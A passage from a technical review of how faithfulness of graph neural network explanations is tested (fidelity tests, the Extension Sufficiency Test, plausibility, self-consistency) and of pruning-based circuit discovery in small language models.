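Azzolin, Teso and colleagues built a benchmark for faithfulness tests, using versions of GSAT, DIR and SMGNN whose explanations they knew to be unfaithful. The models highlight an isolated green or violet node in the coloured-node data, background patches in the digits, all carbon or all hydrogen atoms in MUTAG, and a comma or full stop in the sentences. A good test should reject as many of these explanations as possible.

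Each test allowed up to 50 changes to a graph. A sufficiency test rejected the explanation if any change to the complement altered the prediction or left the model highly uncertain. A necessity test rejected it if any change to R left the prediction unchanged. The table gives the percentage of explanations rejected, with the lowest and highest values across the three models. The last row shows a test the researchers designed themselves.

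| Test | Coloured nodes | Digits | MUTAG | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Robust Fid− | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Robust Fid+ | – | 61–75 | 61–65 | – |
| Complement swap | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Fixed number of deletions from R | – | 44–55 | 53–57 | – |
| Counterfactual fidelity | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
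| Extension Sufficiency Test | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

(A dash means that the explanations had no edges to delete.)

The coloured nodes were the hardest case for most of the tests. The label depends on how many red and blue nodes there are, but Robust Fid− deletes only edges, so it leaves the relevant evidence untouched. The complement swap fails because, in this benchmark, the new complement comes from a graph with the same label. If the original graph has more blue nodes than red, so does the replacement, and the prediction stays the same. The swap has a similar problem with the sentences, since the new words come from a sentence with the same sentiment.

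The complement swap rejected 99% of the explanations on the digits and MUTAG. A test that rejected everything would score even higher, so the researchers also tried explanations that contained all the relevant evidence, such as every blue node in a positive graph or the whole digit with its surroundings. A good sufficiency test should accept these.

| Test | Sufficient explanations rejected, coloured nodes | Sufficient explanations rejected, digits |
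|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 1% | 1–22% |
| Robust Fid− | 0–1% | 1–15% |
| Complement swap | 76–93% | 35–86% |
| Counterfactual fidelity | 13–57% | 7–93% |
| Extension Sufficiency Test | 1% | 1–7% |

On the coloured nodes, the complement swap therefore accepted nearly all the bad explanations and rejected most of the good ones. For example, R might be the five blue nodes of a small positive graph, and the new complement might come from a graph with 40 blue nodes and 30 red ones. The donor's own explanation is its 40 blue nodes, so its complement contains only the 30 red nodes. The combined graph has five blue nodes and 30 red ones, so "negative" is the correct answer.

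This check covers only the two datasets for which the researchers know exactly what determines the label. There is no equivalent check for MUTAG, so we don't know how many good explanations the tests would reject there. The off-distribution problem is also most worrying for MUTAG, because the molecules are cut up.

Necessity tests are a poor choice for detecting label encoding, even when they work as intended. If the classifier predicts the label from the green node alone, deleting that node removes its only signal and changes the output. The test then counts the green node as necessary, although the extractor determined the label from the red and blue nodes. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues conclude that these tests are unsuitable for detecting this kind of failure. Requiring both Fid− and Fid+ doesn't solve the problem, because a green node in a negative graph can pass both.

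### The Extension Sufficiency Test

The sufficiency tests in the table each try one kind of change, and a model can be insensitive to that kind and sensitive to others. The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) keeps R and considers every way of adding back some, all or none of the rest of the graph:

EST(R, G) = the largest value of d(f(G), f(G′)) over all G′ that contain R and lie within G,

where d measures the change in output. If d counts only changes of label, an explanation passes when no G′ changes the label. This is the second condition in the definition of a prime implicant explanation.

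The label-encoding model for the coloured nodes keeps the violet node if blue nodes outnumber red ones and the green node otherwise. Given a graph with three red nodes, two blue ones, one green and one violet, it keeps the green node and outputs "negative".

The Fid− test deletes every node except the green one. No blue or red nodes remain, so blue is not in the majority. The model therefore keeps the green node and outputs "negative" again, which means the explanation passes.

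EST also tries the graphs in between. Leave the violet node in place and consider the 2⁵ = 32 ways of keeping some of the five red and blue nodes. Blue outnumbers red in six of them:

- one blue node and no red ones (two ways),
- both blue nodes and no red ones (one way),
- both blue nodes and one red one (three ways).

In six of the 32 graphs, the extractor switches to the violet node and the model outputs "positive". One such graph is enough for a rejection. If the test instead averaged over all 32 graphs, the change would be only 0.19, and someone would have to decide whether that was large enough for a rejection.

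Larger graphs have too many combinations to try, so in practice EST samples them. It keeps each node outside R with probability one half, then does the same for the remaining edges outside R. In the small graph, each draw has a 3 in 32 chance of including the violet node and a blue majority, so 50 draws will almost certainly produce a change. In a graph with 30 red nodes and 10 blue ones, the chance per draw is about 1 in 5,900. Fifty draws would produce a change to "positive" less than 1% of the time, and 1,000 draws about 16% of the time. The explanation is just as misleading in both graphs, but EST will usually reject it in the small graph and accept it in the larger one.

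This is probably a large part of why EST rejected only about half of the bad explanations for the coloured nodes. When Azzolin, Teso and colleagues increased the number of draws for GSAT, the share EST rejected rose to about 65%, while the other tests gained little or nothing. The sampling is also very unlikely to draw R alone, which is the one graph Fid− checks. Adding that graph to the sample would require only one extra run.

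EST can also reject a faithful explanation because one of the altered graphs is unlike the training data. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues accept this because they prefer false alarms to missed deceptions, and an auditor without access to the model or the data distribution can't tell whether an output changed because the graph was unusual or because the model relied on what the test deleted. That preference seems right for an audit, but it is less helpful for a developer comparing two designs, since the one whose classifier handles fragments better could do better on the test without having better explanations.

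Like other tests of sufficiency, EST can't detect padding, so it needs a companion test that penalises size.

EST also only deletes parts of the input graph, so the carbon-counting model's explanation of 1-nitropropane passes the test. EST can expose that model only on a longer molecule, such as 1-nitrobutane, so an auditor has to run it on a varied set of graphs.

The tests also gave different results for models trained in the usual way. On the coloured nodes, EST rejected 59% of GSAT's explanations, while Fid− rejected only 12% and robust Fid− 6%. For SMGNN, Fid− rejected 54% on average, but the figure varied by 45 points between runs. In the run described in the previous section, EST rejected 99% of the explanations for negative graphs, robust Fid− rejected 98%, and Fid− rejected none.

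### Comparing explanations with random deletions

None of these scores shows how well an arbitrary explanation would have done. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) builds that comparison into the score. Its framework has four measures, including stability, which is how similar the explanations are when the same method runs twice on the same input, and time, which is how long an explanation takes.

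The third measure, effective compactness, comes from deleting edges in order of importance until the prediction changes, up to a limit of 100. It is the number of deletions. The fourth, pertinence, compares that order with random ones. At each step, the test checks whether the explanation's order has lowered the output more than a random order has, and pertinence is the share of steps where it has. (Both measures also have versions that replace node features instead of deleting edges.)

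Nerini and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a random explanation, but they count ties as failures, which can lower scores a lot. If an explanation of the nitro-finding model ranks the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of 1-nitropropane first, the first deletion changes the prediction, so there is only one step to compare. A random order ties with it 40% of the time by also starting with one of those two bonds. A perfect ranking therefore has a pertinence of only 0.6. The researchers acknowledge that ties can push scores below 0.5 and leave a correction to future work.

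They tested eight after-the-fact explainers on ten tasks and generated about two million explanations. The table gives the average edge pertinence for two of the explainers. Input × Gradient multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input.

| Task | GNNExplainer | Input × Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying nodes | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Predicting a number for nodes | 0.48 | 1.00 |
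| Classifying edges | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Predicting a number for edges | 0.60 | 0.97 |

GNNExplainer ranked edges little better than the random baseline, and a much simpler method beat it every time. Ties can't account for the gap, since both methods faced the same tasks. GNNExplainer did better with node features, scoring 0.90 on node classification. Its explanations were also very stable, with scores of at least 0.96, so a method can give nearly the same answer every time and still rank edges poorly.

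Nerini and colleagues attribute the gap to the gradient methods' access to the network's weights. I don't think that can be the whole reason, because GNNExplainer also uses the network's gradients to adjust its mask.

The study didn't include any self-explainable GNNs, so it doesn't show how well their relevance scores would perform. In such a model, the extractor could also choose new nodes after each deletion, so the deletion curve would reflect both the original ranking and the new choices. The proprietary code makes the results difficult to reproduce, but the basic idea is easy to reuse. Any of the tests above can be run on random subgraphs of the same size as R, as Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues did in 2023.

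### What a report of a score must state

Besides separate figures for sufficiency and necessity, a report of a faithfulness score should state at least:

- what the test deleted, replaced or added, whether it changed nodes, edges or features, and where any replacement came from;
- how much it changed at once, and how many altered graphs it tried for each explanation;
- how it measured the change in output, and whether the score is an average or the worst case;
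- whether the altered graph went through the whole model or only the classifier;
- how relevance scores became a subgraph, including any threshold or fixed size;
- how random subgraphs of the same size scored;
- how much the result varied between training runs.

If the score is the percentage of explanations rejected, the report should also give the percentage rejected among explanations known to be sufficient, when the task allows it.

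Azzolin, Longa and colleagues calculated faithfulness scores for GSAT, GISST and RAGE using up to 800 graphs per score, with eight altered copies of each graph for sufficiency and eight for necessity. They compared the probabilities of all the classes and tried explanations containing 30%, 60% and 90% of the edges. The scores, including GSAT's 61 on Motif2, depend on all of these choices.

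## Agreement with human annotation and with the model's own second answer

Researchers often report two other measures instead of the tests in the previous section. Plausibility compares the mask with the parts of the graph that people have marked as important. Self-consistency compares the mask with the one the same model produces when given only the retained subgraph. A model can score well on both and still rely on nodes that its mask drops. Most of the studies below use edge masks, so their scores apply to bonds, not atoms.

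### Scoring a mask against an annotation

In synthetic data, researchers create the annotation along with the graphs. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this for Spurious-Motif, the dataset with misleading bases. The annotation consists of the edges of the motif, which is a cycle, a house or a crane. The base is a tree, a ladder or a wheel. Each motif has a matching base, and b is the probability that the two appear together. When b is 0.9 in the training graphs, each of the other two bases has a probability of 0.05. In the test graphs b is one third, so the base gives no information about the label.

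In molecular datasets, the annotation marks chemical groups instead of planted motifs. The Benzene and 3MR datasets label each molecule by whether it contains a benzene ring or a three-membered ring, so the annotation is the ring's bonds. In Mutagenicity, which other papers call MUTAG, the annotation marks the NO₂ and NH₂ groups. A molecule without any such group has no annotation, so it can't be scored.

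The usual score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen important edge scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one. The earlier figures for how well GSAT and GMT ranked a motif's edges are also AUCs. Suppose the important edges in 1-nitropropane are its two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, and an extractor scores them 0.9 and 0.7. It scores the carbon–nitrogen bond 0.8 and the two carbon–carbon bonds 0.2 and 0.1. The important bond scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an important and an unimportant bond, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 83 out of 100.

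AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds scored 0.72 and the other three scored 0.70, the AUC would be 100, although the classifier would receive every bond at nearly the same strength. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues instead use a weighted intersection over union, which compares the scores with a target of 1 for annotated edges and 0 for the rest. The usual formula divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones, which gives 1.44 / 4.10 = 0.35 in this example. CIGA and GSAT scored only about 0.25 on Motif2 by this measure. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues also avoid AUC, because it doesn't penalise a mask that ranks the nodes correctly but isn't sparse.

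In tests by Tai, Liu and colleagues, GSAT ranked the annotated groups in Mutagenicity almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.0, but its average edge score was 0.44. In a thirty-bond molecule with that average, the scores add up to about 13, and the two bonds of a nitro group can account for at most 2 of that, so most of the weight is on other bonds.

### Plausible masks on models that use something else

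These formulas compare the mask with the annotation and don't include the model's prediction. A perfect match therefore shows that the extractor found the motif, not that the model used only the motif. For example, the carbon-counting model highlights exactly the nitro group in 1-nitropropane, although adding a fourth carbon would change its prediction. Its plausibility would be perfect on a test set of nitro compounds with at most three carbons.

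Azzolin, Teso and colleagues showed in 2026 that a developer can produce such models on purpose. Their method adds one term to the label loss:

label loss + average over nodes of the cross-entropy between score and target.

The target is 1 for the nodes the developer wants to highlight and 0 for the others. With the nitro group as the target, the scores from the first section (0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 for the carbons, 0.95 for the nitrogen, 0.90 for each oxygen) give an extra loss of 0.13. Neither term limits what the model can use to predict the label.

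The benchmark models from the previous section had targets unrelated to the task, and the nodes they highlighted matched those targets with an F1 score of at least 92% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. On MUTAG, accuracy stayed within two points of ordinary training. When Azzolin and colleagues used human annotations as the targets, the models learned to give highly plausible explanations while also relying on attributes outside those explanations. A lender could use this method to highlight an applicant's income and debts while the model also used a protected attribute.

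So plausibility can't certify a model whose developer wants to hide how it works. It is better evidence when nobody has trained the mask to match the annotation, since an extractor that had learned a different cue would be unlikely to pick out the motif. Tai, Liu and colleagues go further and make AUC their main measure. They point out that deletion tests are distorted by unfamiliar inputs and favour overly large explanations. On Mutagenicity, only 0.4% of predictions changed when GAT, a network that uses attention weights as its mask, received just its own explanation. But the average edge score was 0.89, so the explanation included most of the molecule.

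This is a fair criticism of that test, but AUC measures something different. Tai, Liu and colleagues add that *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, verified that the annotations match what self-explainable GNNs rely on. That supports using AUC for similar models trained on the same data. An evaluation of a new model has to check whether the annotations match what that model relies on.

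### Finding the motif and predicting on new data

Plausibility is also used to evaluate models meant to stay accurate on data from a new source, such as motifs attached to unfamiliar bases. Their designers assume that each graph contains an invariant subgraph, which determines the label in the same way across sources, while the rest of the graph varies. They train the extractor to find this subgraph and measure how well it does.

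Azzolin, Longa and colleagues proved in 2025 that even if R matches the invariant subgraph exactly, the model's predictions are not invariant unless R is also strictly sufficient. Without strict sufficiency, some permitted change to the complement, which is the part that differs between sources, changes the output. But the result depends on which changes are permitted, because a change that no real source would produce can violate strict sufficiency without affecting any prediction people care about.

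A second theorem handles degrees. Let L be the average probability that the model gives to the correct label. Then

|L_old − L_new| ≤ average of [k₁(T_old + T_new) + k₂(F_old + F_new) + S_old + S_new].

T measures how far the kept edges are from the invariant ones, and F does the same for node features. S is the average change in output when the complement changes, so an S of 0 means perfect sufficiency. The constants k₁ and k₂ limit how quickly the output can change with the graph and its features. If the extractor is perfect on both sources, T and F are zero. In that case, if S is 0.05 for the old data and 0.15 for the new, the average probability of the correct label can differ by up to 0.20.

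The bound only limits how large the gap can be, so a model with poor sufficiency may still perform equally well on both sources. It also doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that predicted at random everywhere would have no gap.

To check the connection in trained models, the researchers tested LECI, CIGA and GSAT on three motif datasets. For each of the nine pairs of method and dataset, they added the explanations' plausibility and faithfulness and compared the sum with the gap in L between familiar and unfamiliar graphs. The correlation was −0.83 (p = 0.01), so better explanations went with smaller gaps. With accuracy instead of probability, the correlation was −0.74 (p = 0.02).

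The correlation can't show how much faithfulness contributes by itself, because the total also includes plausibility. Nine points from three models are also not much evidence, though the individual cases help a little. CIGA's masks tended to match the motif better than GSAT's but were less sufficient, and CIGA's gaps were still large. LECI had the best plausibility and sufficiency on the two datasets with new types of base, and these were the only cases where the gap was clearly small.

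The experiments leave out F because there was no accepted annotation of which node features should be stable. Eleven of the 13 methods that Azzolin and colleagues list also do nothing to make the features invariant.

### Feeding the explanation back in

Self-consistency needs no annotation. We run the model on G, take the retained subgraph R, and run the model again with R as its input. The model is self-consistent on this graph if the extractor selects all of R again:

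e(R) = R, where R = e(G).

With soft masks, the usual measure is the average absolute difference between the first and second scores.

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, argue that faithfulness, by which they mean only that f(R) = f(G), implies self-consistency, because a model should find the evidence again if R contains what drives the prediction. The implication doesn't hold in general. An extractor could keep the nitro group and carbon 3 on the first pass, but only the nitro group on the second. If the classifier outputs "positive" both times, f(R) = f(G) even though the selection has changed.

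The reverse implication is easy to prove for a hard mask and a classifier that receives only R. If e(R) = R, then

f(R) = g(e(R)) = g(R) = g(e(G)) = f(G).

Training a model to be self-consistent therefore trains it to give the same prediction when the whole complement is missing, which is what Fid− tests. But this training doesn't cover graphs that restore part of the complement or add something new. The carbon-counting model is self-consistent on 1-nitropropane because it keeps the nitro group again when given only that group.

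The researchers first train a self-explainable GNN in the usual way. They then freeze the encoder, which computes the node vectors, and fine-tune the extractor and classifier with an additional loss equal to the difference between the first and second masks. Before fine-tuning, the two masks differed mostly on edges outside the annotation and gave annotated edges nearly the same scores. After fine-tuning, five separately trained copies of SMGNN gave explanations that were more similar to each other and closer to the annotation.

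In a later comparison by Tai and colleagues, this fine-tuning raised SMGNN's AUC on Benzene from 84.4 to 90.1. The share of predictions that changed when the model received only its explanation fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. On Mutagenicity, SMGNN's average edge score fell from about 0.2 to 0.1, and its accuracy rose from 89.5% to 91.2%.

The consistency objective can fail when there is no size penalty. GAT has none, and after consistency training on Mutagenicity its average edge score was 0.9999, meaning it kept nearly the whole molecule. An explanation that keeps the whole molecule is always self-consistent, and none of GAT's predictions changed in the deletion test, but its AUC fell from 91.7 to 81.8. With a size penalty added, the AUC was 98.3 and the average edge score was about 0.1.

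### Why the second mask differs

In May 2026, Tai, Liu and colleagues explained how the scores can change even though the model's weights stay the same. An edge's score depends on the vectors of its two end nodes, and those vectors contain information about the nodes' surroundings. In the bare message passing from the first section, an oxygen's vector after two rounds changes from (1, 2, 3) to (0, 2, 3) when the extractor receives only the nitro group, so the score of the nitrogen–oxygen bond can change too.

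This doesn't explain why annotated edges mostly keep their scores. The researchers hypothesize that training gives some edges a stable signal for a high score and others a stable signal for a low one, while the rest have no signal of their own, so their scores depend on their surroundings. A stronger size penalty leaves less total score to distribute, which first pushes unimportant edges towards low scores. If the penalty is too strong, even important edges lose their stable signals.

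To test this, the researchers used SMGNN on BA-2Motifs and measured how much each edge's score changed on the second pass and how much its neighbours' scores changed on average. Under weak penalties, the two changes were more closely correlated for edges outside the motif than for edges inside it. The correlation for motif edges rose with the penalty, and at the strongest setting it could exceed the correlation for the other edges. SMGNN's accuracy also fell from 95–97% to 81% at that setting, which fits the idea that the motif's edges no longer had stable scores.

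The evidence is suggestive at best. Neighbouring edges share a node, and a change in that node's vector affects both scores, so we would expect some correlation even if the hypothesis were wrong. The shift between the two groups of edges is more informative than the correlation. Tai, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the three kinds of edge from behaviour and have no rigorous causal proof.

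Their supporting theorem adds little. It gives a total score that is enough, with probability q, to accommodate all the edges. Each edge without a signal contributes its average score plus ½√(q / (1 − q)) to this total. At q = 0.8, the added amount is 1, the highest score an edge can have. When q is 0.8 or higher, the total is therefore at least as large as the edges could ever need.

### Correcting unstable scores

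The same researchers use the second pass to correct the first, a method they call Self-Denoising. If an edge's score is m on the first pass and m′ on the second, the corrected score is

max(0, (1 − η · |m − m′|) · m),

where η sets the strength. Take η = 1 and an edge whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.3. The difference is 0.6, so the corrected score is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. An edge that moves from 0.80 to 0.78 gets 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784. The unstable edge ranked first before the correction and now ranks second. Any η above 0.19 would reverse the order. The formula also penalises increases, so an edge that rises from 0.3 to 0.9 ends up at 0.12.

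A large η can also change the prediction, because the classifier receives different weights. If the model samples edges with the scores as probabilities, the expected probability of a label shifts by at most η times the sum of m · |m − m′|. For the two edges above, that sum is 0.54 + 0.016 = 0.556. To guarantee a shift of at most 0.1, η must be at most about 0.18, which is slightly too low to correct the ranking. The actual shift may be much smaller than this limit.

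Tai, Liu and colleagues fine-tune the classifier on the corrected masks for ten passes through the data and choose the η with the best accuracy on held-out graphs. Values of 0.5 or 1 usually worked well. The correction adds 4–6% to the computing time. Combining five separately trained models, which the 2025 paper by Tai and colleagues proposed, adds about 400%. Using both methods worked better than combining models alone.

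The table compares the AUC of the original masks with the results of Self-Denoising and of consistency training.

| Model | Benzene, original | Benzene, Self-Denoising | Benzene, consistency training | Mutagenicity, original | Mutagenicity, Self-Denoising | Mutagenicity, consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 83.5 | 87.4 | 85.1 | 91.7 | 93.1 | 81.8 |
| CAL | 77.6 | 79.1 | 88.7 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 96.5 |
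| SMGNN | 84.4 | 88.1 | 90.1 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| GSAT | 90.7 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.4 |

With this type of GNN, Self-Denoising raised the AUC in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets. With two other types, it lowered the AUC very slightly in a few cases.

These are improvements in plausibility. The results of the deletion test were mixed. For GAT on Mutagenicity, the share of changed predictions rose from 0.4% to 1.2%, which the researchers attribute to unfamiliar inputs and the redundancy of the original explanation.

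A more basic problem is that an edge with an unstable score can still affect the prediction. In the example, the classifier first received the unstable edge at 90% of full strength. If a designer displays the corrected 0.36 next to the original prediction, the picture is tidier but shows less accurately what the classifier received. The model has to predict again from the corrected mask for the mask and prediction to match.

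Cai and colleagues run the extractor repeatedly and multiply each new mask by the previous one. After three passes, an edge that scores 0.9 each time ends up at 0.73, and one that scores 0.5 each time ends up at 0.125. On Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9, this raised GSAT's AUC for finding the motif from 72.0 to 80.5 with one underlying GNN. But that model's accuracy stayed at 44% on graphs where the base was no longer a useful clue, compared with 33% for guessing.

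They also prove that, if the extractor is flexible enough, at least one optimal sequence uses the same mask in every pass. They prove this by repeating a mask that is optimal for a single pass. The proof doesn't show that every optimal sequence is consistent, or that a consistent mask is a good explanation.

### A self-consistent code

A self-consistent explanation can still encode the label in the choice of nodes. Take the label-encoding model for the coloured nodes, which keeps the violet node if blue nodes outnumber red ones and the green node if not. Now add one rule: if the input has only one node, the extractor keeps it. For the graph with three red and five blue nodes, the results are:

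| Input | Node kept | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole graph | Violet | Positive |
| The violet node alone | Violet | Positive |
| The whole graph without two of the blue nodes | Green | Negative |

In the first two rows, the explanation is perfectly self-consistent and passes Fid−. In the third, the answer changes even though the violet node is still there, so the explanation isn't sufficient.

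Consistency training would encourage the added rule because it penalises the extractor for dropping a node it kept on the first pass. This model's consistency loss is zero, so the model would still be at the optimum if that loss were added to the losses in the label-encoding theorem.

An edge mask can't select an isolated node, but it can encode the label in the same way if each graph contains a joined pair of green nodes and a joined pair of violet ones. The extractor keeps the violet pair's edge for positive graphs and the green pair's edge for negative ones. It may not need a special rule for the second pass, because masking edges leaves all the nodes and their features in place. An extractor that receives the sum of all the node vectors, as in the original coloured-node experiments, can count red and blue again and select the same edge.

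## Masks over a language model's own units

Researchers also train masks over a language model's internal units to find the circuit that carries out a task, such as closing a quotation. The training is much like that of a GNN's mask, and some of the failures are the same.

### What counts as a unit

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Most are transformers, which keep a vector for each token and update it layer by layer. The vector's entries are called residual channels. Attention layers move information between tokens through units called attention heads. Each head compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it copies. MLP layers then process each token separately through units called neurons.

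In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) use very small units. Each unit is a neuron, a channel of a query, key or value, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. The edges are the nonzero weights between units. The simplest MLP circuit, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel, has three units and two edges.

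A GNN's extractor produces a new mask for each molecule, but here the same mask is used for every prompt in a task and every token in the prompt. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in Python code, each with two possible continuations, such as ending a string with a single or a double quote.

### How the pruning works

The model's own weights stay fixed. For each task, the procedure is as follows:

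1. Every unit i gets a parameter τᵢ between −1 and 1. A step function H turns it into a mask value, which is 1 if τᵢ is above 0 and 0 otherwise.
2. The model runs on a batch of prompts from the task. In place of its activation xᵢ, each unit outputs H(τᵢ)·xᵢ + (1 − H(τᵢ))·μᵢ, where μᵢ is its average activation over the pretraining text. A kept unit works as usual, and a dropped one outputs the same number every time.
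3. The loss is the task loss plus c·k, where k is the number of kept units and c is a small weight.
4. A smooth substitute for the step function supplies the gradient, much as in straight-through training, and the optimiser adjusts the τ values.
5. After training, a search finds the number of units that just reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

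The objective is the same as in a GNN with a size penalty. It rewards correct predictions and penalizes each item kept. Gao and colleagues started with c, the penalty per unit, at 0.0001, so that a unit would stay only if it lowered the task loss by more than that. They then tuned the settings for each combination of model and task, using 256 pruning runs per combination. Results were poor in the early runs but much better in the late ones. The pruned models' probabilities were often badly calibrated, so the researchers also rescaled and shifted the final outputs, though they say it is unclear whether this is principled.

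### Smaller circuits in sparse models

In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so the connections among even a few dozen units are hard to follow. Gao and colleagues therefore trained weight-sparse models, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

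Gao and colleagues then pruned a sparse model and a dense one that predicted the pretraining text about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Their main measure of size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models somewhat. Ten neurons that take input from the same ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model but might have only a handful in a sparse one. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of similar ability, so they don't expect to train frontier models this way.

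The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The last token of the string has a constant query, so the head finds the opening quote and copies its type to the position where the model must predict the closing one. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the network.

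Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the detector outputs 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. Over ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, so the model should wrongly predict one closing bracket.

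Gao and colleagues found that the complete, unpruned model and dense models of similar ability do make this mistake on long lists. They also put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, which made the model close the list with two brackets. These results are better evidence than a low task loss because the researchers used the circuit to predict behavior on new prompts, then tested the prediction on the network with all its units running.

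They chose the circuits they interpreted by hand for their apparent simplicity, spent about a day on each, and removed some leftover units manually.

### The checks in the original paper

The model still reaches the target loss when every unit outside the circuit is set to its average. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient, but the pruning optimised for exactly this result. The paper's test of necessity is more independent of the pruning objective. When Gao and colleagues set only the circuit's units to their averages, performance on the task collapsed. But this test removes the whole circuit at once, as Fid+ does with a subgraph, so a circuit with one indispensable unit and many irrelevant ones could also pass.

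The researchers acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. Among other things, this test requires that the result stay the same when a dropped unit is set to any value it takes on real text, not just its average. They found this much harder to satisfy. They defend using averages by arguing that unusual combinations of activations should hurt performance much more often than they help.

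That is probably true of a circuit chosen in advance. But the pruning compares a huge number of possible circuits and keeps one that does well, so it can find the rare combinations that help.

### Masks on connections and on larger parts

Other methods differ in what they mask, what a dropped part contributes and what they train the circuit to reproduce.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) masks the connections between attention heads and MLP layers. A dropped connection carries the activation from a corrupted prompt, a slightly changed version of the original that calls for a different answer. For a prompt about a war that lasted "from the year 1743 to 17", the corrupted version might have a different starting year. The loss compares the circuit's output probabilities with the full model's and doesn't use the correct answer.

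Edge pruning perfectly recovered the circuits of two small transformers compiled from known programs. In CodeLlama-13B, it found circuits that matched the full model's performance on a logic task while using about 1,500 of the model's 3.88 million connections (0.04%). But the mask treats each attention head or MLP layer as a single block, so it can't show which neurons inside a block matter.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, train masks for whole blocks, attention heads and individual neurons at the same time. Each part outputs a mixture of its normal and corrupted activations:

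m · normal + (1 − m) · corrupted.

One test of the method used GPT-2, a small, older language model with 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", the method kept 37 heads and 1,333 neurons. When the task was to decide which of two people receives something, called indirect object identification (IOI), it kept 21 heads but about two thirds of the neurons.

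On the IOI task, edge pruning kept 41 heads. Its circuit and the node-mask circuit both preferred the right name by about the same margin as the full model. But edge pruning's output probabilities were closer to the full model's, with a divergence of 0.36 compared with 0.60 for the node masks. Two circuits can therefore match the model's score on a task about equally well even though one differs more from the model in its other predictions. Haider and colleagues note that their masks show which units remain but not which of them exchange information. Their method used about a fifth of edge pruning's memory. A later conference version, *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, reports at least a threefold saving.

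*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) masks both weights and connections and sets whatever it drops to zero. An extra loss term pushes the network *without* the circuit towards equal probabilities for all answers. CAL does the same with the complement of the subgraph it keeps.

| Method | Parts under the mask | Output of a dropped part | Target of training |
|---|---|---|---|
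| Gao and colleagues | Single units | Its average over the pretraining text | The correct answer |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Connections between heads and layers | Its activation on a corrupted prompt | The full model's probabilities |
| Haider and colleagues | Blocks, heads and neurons | Its activation on a corrupted prompt | The full model's probabilities |
| Yu, Niu and colleagues | Weights and connections | Zero | The full model's answer |

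Gao and colleagues object to replacing the activations of removed units with those from a paired prompt. If both prompts contain the same variable name, the units that copy the name have nearly the same activation in both. The mask can then remove these units without hurting performance, even though the model needs them to do the task.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026) repeated the main experiment on small two-layer models trained on simple stories. The models had to choose "he" or "she" after a name, choose "him" or "her" in a sentence about two people, and end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. Drori counted units, not edges, and the main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on both pronoun tasks, as did two of the three sparse models on the punctuation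 task. The circuits also looked interpretable.

Drori then tested whether the circuits matched what the models did. The first test changed the answers to the "he" or "she" task. A prompt with a woman's name, such as "when rita went to the woods,", had to continue with "when", and a prompt with a man's name had to continue with "is". The model had no reason to learn such a rule. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units that gave the required word a probability of more than 95%, compared with about 10 units for a similar loss on the real task.

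Pruning can't change any weights, but it selects from a very large number of possible circuits. A network with 10,000 units has more than 10⁸⁷ different subsets of 30 units. Drori cites earlier work in which masks made even networks with random weights do well on vision tasks.

The real ability took 10 units and the nonsense version took 30, which is somewhat reassuring, as Drori says. But without a nonsense version for comparison, a researcher who finds a 30-unit circuit can't tell whether the model already had the ability or the pruning assembled it.

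### Circuits that work differently from the model

Another of Drori's circuits gets the pronoun right without the full model's attention pattern. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit includes that head's value channels but none of its queries or keys, so the head attends equally to every token.

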